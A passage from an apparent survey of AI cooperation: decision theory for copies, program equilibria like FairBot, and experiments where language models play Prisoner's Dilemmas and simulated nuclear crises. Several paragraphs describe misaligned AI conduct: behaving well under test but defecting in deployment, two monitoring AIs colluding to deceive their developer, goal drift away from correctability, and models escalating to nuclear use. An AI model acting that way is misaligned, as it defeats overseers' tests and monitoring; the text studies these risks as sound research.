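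Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see sabotage as a possible source of stability. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

This differs from Root's one-round game, in which each side sabotages the other whatever the other does. A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival can avoid sabotage by showing restraint. States would therefore have to prefer holding back when their rivals also held back, and be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests relying instead on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

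The race between states could also affect whether people and AI can live together peacefully. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that building the institutions for coexistence requires enough stability among the competing powers. A government that fears falling behind, for example, may be unwilling to let its AI systems spend computing power on their own goals, even if doing so would make the systems less likely to attack.

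## Which ways of cooperating are open to machines but not to people?

People who don't trust each other can still cooperate if they have reputations to protect or courts to enforce their contracts. Neither helps in a single encounter that one side may not survive. AI systems may have other ways to cooperate, because developers can copy them exactly and let them read each other's code. Some might also be able to change their own goals and show others that they have.

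### A game against one's twin

Suppose an AI plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two can't communicate and will never meet again. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Philosophers disagree about what the AI should do, because two versions of expected utility theory give opposite answers.

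Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would bring about. The AI's choice has no effect on its copy's choice, so the AI should use the same probability p that the copy cooperates, whichever action it is considering:

cooperate: 3p

defect: 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Defecting is worth exactly 1 more whatever p is, so the AI should defect.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent could expect if it learned that it had taken that action. A copy that runs the same program on the same information will almost certainly make the same choice. If s is the probability that it does, the values are

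cooperate: 3s

defect: 4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s

Cooperating is better when s is above two-thirds. With an exact copy, s is close to 1, so cooperating is worth almost 3 and defecting is worth little more than 1.

The best argument for the causal theory involves a friend of the AI who has already seen the copy's choice. Whatever that choice was, the friend would want the AI to defect, because defecting adds 1 to the AI's payoff. It seems odd to cooperate when a better-informed friend would certainly advise against it. On this view, evidential reasoners mistake a sign of a good result for a cause of it.

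The best argument for the evidential theory is that its followers do better. Two evidential reasoners get 3 each and two causal reasoners get 1 each, as both kinds could have predicted. A causal theorist can reply that the evidential reasoners were lucky to have cooperative twins, and that each would have got 4 by defecting. But if two identical programs receive the same information and use no randomness, one can't defect while the other cooperates.

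The argument is older than modern AI. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote a version by J. V. Howard, who compared two rational players to two good students who do the same sum and must get the same answer. Binmore objected to players assuming that everyone reasons as they do. He compared players who assume this to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. The objection is strong for people, who rarely know that someone else thinks exactly as they do, but weaker for copies of an AI, which may have good evidence that they are running the same program.

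### Agents that predict themselves

An evidential reasoner has to work out how much its own choice reveals about other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a general theory of how it could do this. AIXI has hypotheses only about its environment. An "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. When it considers an action, it shifts weight towards the universes in which it would take that action:

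w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

Here λ is a possible universe, h is the history so far, w is the weight the agent gives to λ, and λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that universe. If other agents in the favored universes run similar programs, the agent also changes its prediction of what they will do, even if it does not believe it is influencing them.

The paper's main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. They care only about the present round, so they don't fear retaliation. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is its copy. If the other isn't a copy, the agent assumes that their strategies come independently from the same pool. Cooperating earns the agent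 2 instead of 1 if the other is a copy, and 1 less than defecting if it isn't. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

If α is 0.2, both agents begin by defecting. Every round in which their moves match makes it more likely that they are copies, since copies always match and unrelated agents might not. Let m be the share of strategies in the pool that would have defected in every round so far. The probability of facing a copy is then

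α / (α + (1 − α)m)

which is above one half if α > m / (1 + m). With α at 0.2, the agents switch to cooperation when m falls below a quarter, and they never go back. But if a quarter or more of the pool would defect forever, m never falls that far, and neither agent ever cooperates.

The outcome thus depends on the initial α. The paper argues that α should be large because the agents, like AIXI, give more weight to shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of that length.

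Standard game theory has no name for the state these agents reach, so the paper defines two new kinds of equilibrium. A subjective embedded equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions:

- Each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others.
- Each agent correctly predicts what actually happens. It may be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

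An embedded equilibrium requires each strategy to be the best one given the real links between the agents. How the others would act if an agent did something it never does can't be observed in the course of play, so the definition includes a rule q, called the dependency distribution, that specifies their response. In a Nash equilibrium, the others are assumed to carry on as before. But if a developer has made all the agents share one program, q can specify that an agent that defected would meet another defector. Mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

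The convergence theorem covers agents that repeat a game forever, know their payoffs, see every move and play best responses to their beliefs. Their beliefs must contain a grain of truth about the universe they are in and must not rule out any sequence of actions in advance. Under these assumptions, play eventually comes within any chosen ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, it comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. The paper shows that suitable beliefs exist, partly by extending the work on reflective oracles.

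These guarantees become very weak when agents also have to learn their payoffs. Any set of non-random strategies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because each agent could be convinced that departing from its strategy would bring disaster.

The theory also assumes evidential reasoning instead of defending it against the causal theory. The paper gives two reasons for this choice. Evidential reasoning opens new routes to cooperation, and the theory is more relevant to today's AI models because they also learn to predict actions and observations together. The first is a good reason to want agents that reason this way, but it doesn't show that they reason correctly.

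### Programs that read each other

If programs can read each other's code, even players who accept causal decision theory can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Each player's choice of program can therefore causally affect what the other side does. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

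The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to work by R. Preston McAfee in 1984. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used it in 2004 to prove a folk theorem for program games.

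This equilibrium is fragile, because renaming a variable in one program is enough to stop the two from cooperating. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only the ones they had thought of. Systems from rival AI companies would almost never match exactly.

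A better program would look at what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. Running the other program to find out fails when that program does the same, since neither ever halts. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this problem, one using proofs and the other using chance.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

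It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. In fact they cooperate, thanks to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be any statement, and let □P mean that P has a proof. Löb's theorem is:

if the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P

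Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The theorem's condition is hard to meet, so the theorem does not produce proofs out of nothing, though it may seem to. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that if P is a contradiction, the theorem reduces to Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. FairBot meets the condition because its programmer wrote it to make P true whenever it finds a proof of P.

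The two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, for example because they are written in different programming languages. Let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Their programs guarantee □A → B and □B → A, and from these the system can prove both A and B. A real program can't search forever, but the result also holds for versions that check every proof up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. Such a search would still take far too long in practice.

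FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. It is an improvement only if exploiting them is acceptable, and outside a mathematical game, an unconditional cooperator might be acting for a person who was too trusting.

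Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The researchers also settled an open question about FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0. Cooperating by default therefore leaves a program open to exploitation, even by FairBot.

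### Cooperation by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove much about the output of a large neural network. A program can still run such a network to see what it does. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) uses chance to prevent an endless chain of simulations. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would act towards it and copies that action.

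If two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The probability that a chain contains more than n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the average length is 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the average is ten programs, and only about one chain in 200 has more than 50. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

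To see whether an opponent could gain by defecting, let q be the probability that its program cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. The probability that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates is then

r = ε + (1 − ε)q

The simulated opponent and the real one use separate random numbers, so the opponent's expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is

3qr + 4(1 − q)r + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − q + 3r

Substituting for r gives

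1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

If ε is below two-thirds, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 3. With ε at 0.1, a program that always defects gets only 1.3. If ε were above two-thirds, ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate so often regardless of its opponent that defecting would give the opponent a higher payoff.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player. His method turns strategies for repeated games into programs for games played only once. A smaller ε leaves less for defectors to exploit but takes more computing time, because the chains of simulations get longer. At an ε of 0.01, a chain averages 100 programs.

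*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states that the method doesn't generally work for three or more players. If each of three programs simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. When ε is less than one half, that is more than one, so the simulations can multiply forever. If all the programs used the same random numbers, they could stop at the same depth.

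The two approaches are compatible. Oesterheld proved in his 2022 note that FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot is modified because ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with defectors. Rival developers therefore wouldn't have to agree on a method in advance. But all these programs would fail to cooperate with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

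### Can an agent fake its code or its similarity?

Real AI systems would rarely see everything about each other. A company might let outsiders send questions to its model but not inspect the network. Even full access might not be enough, because people can't reliably work out how a network will act in every situation from the billions of numbers that make it up.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about their opponents. They prove that this information is useless if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. Without randomisation, the possible equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. An AI that can tell tests from real situations can make this kind of switch by behaving well in every test and defecting in real situations.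 This would also defeat ε-grounded FairBot, which relies on its opponent acting the same way in simulations as in reality.

An agent could also pretend to be a copy. Suppose an evidential reasoner meets apparent copies of itself, and a fraction f of them are fakes that always defect. Real copies make the same choice it does, so it expects 3(1 − f) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates if f is below two-thirds. Each fake it cooperates with gets 4, more than any real copy can get. If successful types become more common, fakes will spread until real copies stop cooperating. Cooperation based on similarity therefore needs evidence that is hard to forge, such as a developer's secure record of which program is running.

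### Tests with language models

Language models can now write the programs for such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models understood such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted which would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. It was right 84 percent of the time when they replaced almost all names in the code with meaningless strings. The models tested are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

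The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten times, and between plays the agents could see each other's previous code and rewrite their own. The two games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players moved around a grid collecting coins. Each coin gave its collector a point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour took two points from the other player.

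All three types tended to do best when paired with cooperative agents. The others exploited these agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle into being either all cooperative or all deceptive. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

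This is weak evidence that readable code itself produces cooperation, because ten rounds already leave room for strategies like tit for tat. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time, and many turned into versions of tit for tat. A single round would have been a better test of program equilibrium. The experiment does show that language models can write programs that respond to an opponent's code, a task left to human theorists in earlier work. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models, in place of formal proofs, as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

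### Threats that do less harm

Even agents that fail to agree might still limit the damage. In Clifton's example of a threat, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses. Suppose the target is a company with an AI agent that bargains for it. The company could change the agent's goals so that the agent treats the deletion of a certain worthless file as exactly as bad as the real harm. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the threatener than doing the real harm, the threatener will prefer to threaten to delete the file.

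Let f be the probability that the agent refuses to give in. The company can expect

−5(1 − f) − 10f = −5 − 5f from the real threat

−5(1 − f) = −5 + 5f from the threat to the file

With f at 0.2, its expected payoff improves from −6 to −4, and the threatener does slightly better too. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. It is safe because neither side loses by the change whatever f is, so nobody has to know f.

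But f has to stay the same, so the agent must bargain over the file just as it would have bargained over the real harm. If it refused more often, the threatener would go back to the real threat, and if it gave in more often, the company would pay more. Carrying out the threat against the file must also be only slightly better for the threatener than carrying out the real one. In the original game, a threat was worth making if the target had more than a 2 in 7 chance of giving in. If the threatener lost 1 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat, any chance above 1 in 6 would be enough, and the company would face more threats.

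People can't easily use this method. A person would struggle to care deeply about a worthless file, and would find it even harder to convince a blackmailer that they did.

### Changing one's goals to earn trust

An AI might also change its goals to make itself a more attractive partner, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggested in 2020. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could give itself a penalty of 2 for betraying a partner that cooperates, which would lower its payoff for that betrayal from 4 to 2. If both players did this, their payoffs would be those of the game of peace and strike, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

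Mutual defection would also remain an equilibrium, so the players would still need some reason to expect cooperation. If only one AI changed its goals, it would neither gain nor lose, because the other player would still defect and the penalty wouldn't apply to defecting against a defector.

Others must see the new goals and be confident that they will last. Otherwise the AI could restore its old goals once its partner has committed. Miller and his coauthors say that an AI might also change its goals to make its threats, as well as its promises, more believable, and that AIs under intense competition might end up with nearly the same goals. They see this as a challenge to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's intelligence places no limits on its goals.

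An AI that adapts its goals to please trading partners may also drift away from the goals its developers gave it, including any willingness to accept correction. The partners' approval would not protect the developers from this, because the partners might want the AI to serve them instead.

### Unequal bargains and collusion

Readable code makes good outcomes possible without ruling out bad ones. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Code can also enforce very unequal terms. For example, a program could cooperate half the time with an opponent that always cooperates with it, and defect against everyone else. A player facing this program averages 1.5 by always cooperating and 1 by refusing, while the program's owner averages 3.5 if the other player cooperates. The folk theorem allows the same unequal bargain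 in repeated games, but here it takes only one round. The chance to impose such terms gives players a reason to publish their programs first, as in a commitment race.

Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population of programs would reach if the more successful ones became more common. With eight programs available, including FairBot and one that always defects, every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. With ten, 97.5 percent did. This is encouraging, but the eight programs included no extortionist like the one above.

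In the same paper's simulations, greater transparency generally led to more cooperation, which isn't always good for people. Suppose a developer uses two AI systems to check each other's work, and each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct. If both would rather that neither reported than that both did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means keeping quiet. If they could read each other's code, they could deceive the developer more easily.

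## How do current AI systems behave when they face each other?

FairBot's programmer can prove how it will act towards a copy of itself, but nobody can do this for an AI system built on a large language model. Researchers instead have such systems play games and record their choices. In one experiment from February 2026, the systems played a game in which they had nuclear weapons.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

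Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through invented crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

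Payne also added accidents to the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, including an alert or a threat, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. The simulation told only that model that the change was accidental.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations, which Payne calls signalling, in 20 of the study's 21 games (95 percent). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 games (95 percent). In 76 percent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on major cities. Press accounts differ on whether the headline figure of 95 percent refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use, but Payne reports it for both. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, uses it for tactical use.

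Each model led a country 14 times. The table shows how often it reached each level:

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

"Tactical use" covers every action at or above that level. Two of the higher steps are threats against cities, so the figures may somewhat overstate how often the models fired a weapon. The last column is also misleading for GPT-5.2, which never chose all-out war but twice chose a slightly less extreme action that an accident then escalated. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that both games ended immediately, so the model had no chance to respond. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

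GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two games out of six, after winning all six without one.

Part of the reason is that GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude expected a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won. Claude had based its wrong forecast on GPT-5.2's behavior in earlier turns, when the game was not about to end.

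The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the prompt included a warning that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that the other faced annihilation. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model chose any of them in 21 games. The most accommodating action the models took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated in the next turn after only 27 percent of them.

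Playing against a copy didn't reliably lead to peace either. Two copies of Claude began using nuclear weapons in the fourth turn and finished their game in the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Did the rules cause the escalation?

In each turn of Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A side won outright once it was five points ahead. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and the rules included no reward for conceding.

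This makes the game a poor test of whether AI systems can find a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon's puzzle arises because fighting destroys things the two sides could share. In Payne's game, fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score counted only territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A model could still hold back to avoid deaths, as GPT-5.2 perhaps did in the games without deadlines, but it then lost.

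League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation depends more on a game's rules than on the AI models playing it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their own game between two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking them from a menu. The two countries avoided war, and did so again after one received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that country the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons.

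League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have fixed goals and whether they choose from a menu. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay also criticises Payne's scenarios, arguing that they are too abstract to reveal much about how real crises escalate. He simulates more specific conflicts, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. Nuclear use tends to occur when one side is about to lose the conventional fighting, and usually stays limited. The simulations most often end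 in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

Keay gives no rates, so his results can't be compared directly with Payne's. Both find that models may use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, but they disagree, mainly about what happens afterward.

### One model, very different answers

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2 on nuclear decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in scenarios written by international relations experts. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. It could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

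*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the opposite result. The model advises the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. Launching always wins, and the victim can't retaliate. The prompt says the country's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when its side was already winning.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use |
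|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a government, no opponent | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leading a country against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leading a country against another model | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move of a game, victim can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The percentages measure slightly different things, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using them in each decision, it would do so at least once in 20 percent of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with deadlines. This explains some of the gap between the first row and the others, but not a rate of 100 percent.

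Small changes to the prompt can also affect what a model does. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with an English prompt and in 17 percent with a Japanese translation of it. When its side was winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs with the English prompt. This rose to 93 percent when the prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, and was 37 percent when the prompt, still otherwise in English, told it to write the analysis in Japanese.

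A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect real policies, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

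### Six kinds of game

The nuclear studies cover one extreme kind of situation. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started with about 1,600 entries in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that it judged to involve several parties whose choices affect each other. For each of these, GPT-5.1 chose the simple two-player games that could describe the problem, three on average, and wrote a story for every pairing of risk and game. It then removed the unrealistic or muddled stories, leaving 1,535.

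In one scenario, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same choice. Both countries would rather have limits than an arms race, but each would most like to race ahead while the other holds back, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

Fifteen models each played against themselves, making one choice without communicating. The table shows how often they made the choice that maximized the two players' total payoff.

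| Game | Stories | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36%, 92% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Coordination (both want to match) | 180 | 80% | 50%, 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes (both want to match, but prefer different options) | 141 | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96%, 100% |

The overall average was 61 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 87 percent. More capable models didn't consistently do better than weaker ones.

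In theory, agents that maximise their own payoff should score low in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt result is more worrying, because an agent has no reason to defect in that game unless it fears that the other will. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas but only 31 percent of the Stag Hunts, the reverse of what we would expect from an agent that responds to payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash fits the theory better, having cooperated in 18 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 85 percent of the Stag Hunts.

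The stories have a large effect on the models' behavior. When Cobben and colleagues showed the models only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, without the stories, they defected about 91 percent of the time. Adding the payoffs to a story also made most models more selfish, though a few hardly changed. A model's choices in a bare table of numbers are therefore a poor guide to how it would act as an agent with a realistic task, and vice versa.

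### Messages, contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues then tested five ways of improving the outcomes on six models. They added text to the story saying that the players could exchange messages, sign a binding contract, agree on penalties for breaking a deal, pay each other, or get advice from a trusted mediator. All five helped on average. The mediator raised the share of socially best choices the most, by 31 percentage points from 62 percent, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points.

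In Chicken, crashes, in which neither player swerved, rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and to 38 percent with contracts. A player who is sure that the other will swerve does better by going straight, so telling both players that the other will swerve encourages both to go straight. A mediator can avoid this by telling one player to swerve and the other to go straight.

The mediator's success depends partly on models obeying it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to follow a recommendation to cooperate still does better by defecting, so a mediator can help there only if models follow its recommendations anyway. An agent with firm instructions to get the best deal for its user might be less likely to do so. The experiments also only told the models that a contract or mediator existed, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would trust one in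 practice or try to get around it.

### Do models learn to take turns and hold grudges?

Cobben and colleagues let the models choose only once in each story, but agents that trade or negotiate will often meet again. Payne describes a 2025 study of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that he did with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. It covered nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments where the more successful strategies became more common. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous when hostile players surrounded them. Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly.

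Payne sees parallels with the personalities in his nuclear games, which used later models from the same companies. The parallel is loose for OpenAI, because GPT-5.2's restraint disappeared as soon as there was a deadline.

Elif Akata and colleagues studied a different weakness in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). In a repeated Battle of the Sexes, people typically take turns, so each gets their preferred option half the time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. It could predict the alternating pattern when asked but didn't act on this. Akata and colleagues suggested having the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In Kang's later simulations with a small Qwen model, this step alone rarely led to cooperative patterns.

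Experiments with scripted partners make it easier to see what a model responds to. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners who varied in reputation, strategy and facial expression. They based the experiment on an earlier one with people so they could compare the two. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated more with partners who were generous, had a good reputation, or showed joy after mutual cooperation.

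People react to these things too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of the partner's strategy was 0.18 for people, 0.32 for Gemini, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Claude. Some of the difference may arise because runs of one model vary less than people do, and this measure rises when there is less unexplained variation.

Small models also differ from people in how they respond to keeping the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed, which makes sense because a partner who stays can return favors. Most of the open models either cooperated about equally in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed.

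### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and several studies suggest that this makes them more selfish. The usual test is a public goods game. Suppose four players can each put one unit into a common pot, which is doubled and then shared equally. Each unit contributed returns two units to the group but only ½ to the player who contributed it, so each player does best by contributing nothing.

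In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game in groups of four. It cooperated about 60 percent less often when it first worked through five or six steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its answer had nearly the same effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also links reasoning models to free-riding in these games.

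A player in a single round who cares only about its own payoff should pay nothing, so these models may have worked out the game correctly. A better test of judgment is whether a model can tell when cooperating is in its own interest. De Melo and colleagues used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. The older models sometimes defected anyway, but newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost every time. In the 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, some of the newer models cooperated to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round, as standard theory predicts.

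The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. Cobben and colleagues had another AI classify over 12,000 pieces of reasoning from four models. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common before bad joint outcomes than before good ones, while reasoning about everyone's total benefit was 21 points more common before good ones. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the choices, but it is consistent with the finding that showing models the payoffs makes most of them more selfish.

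### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model can also cooperate without responding to the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with probability p.

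If all six pay an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep

40 × (1 − p)

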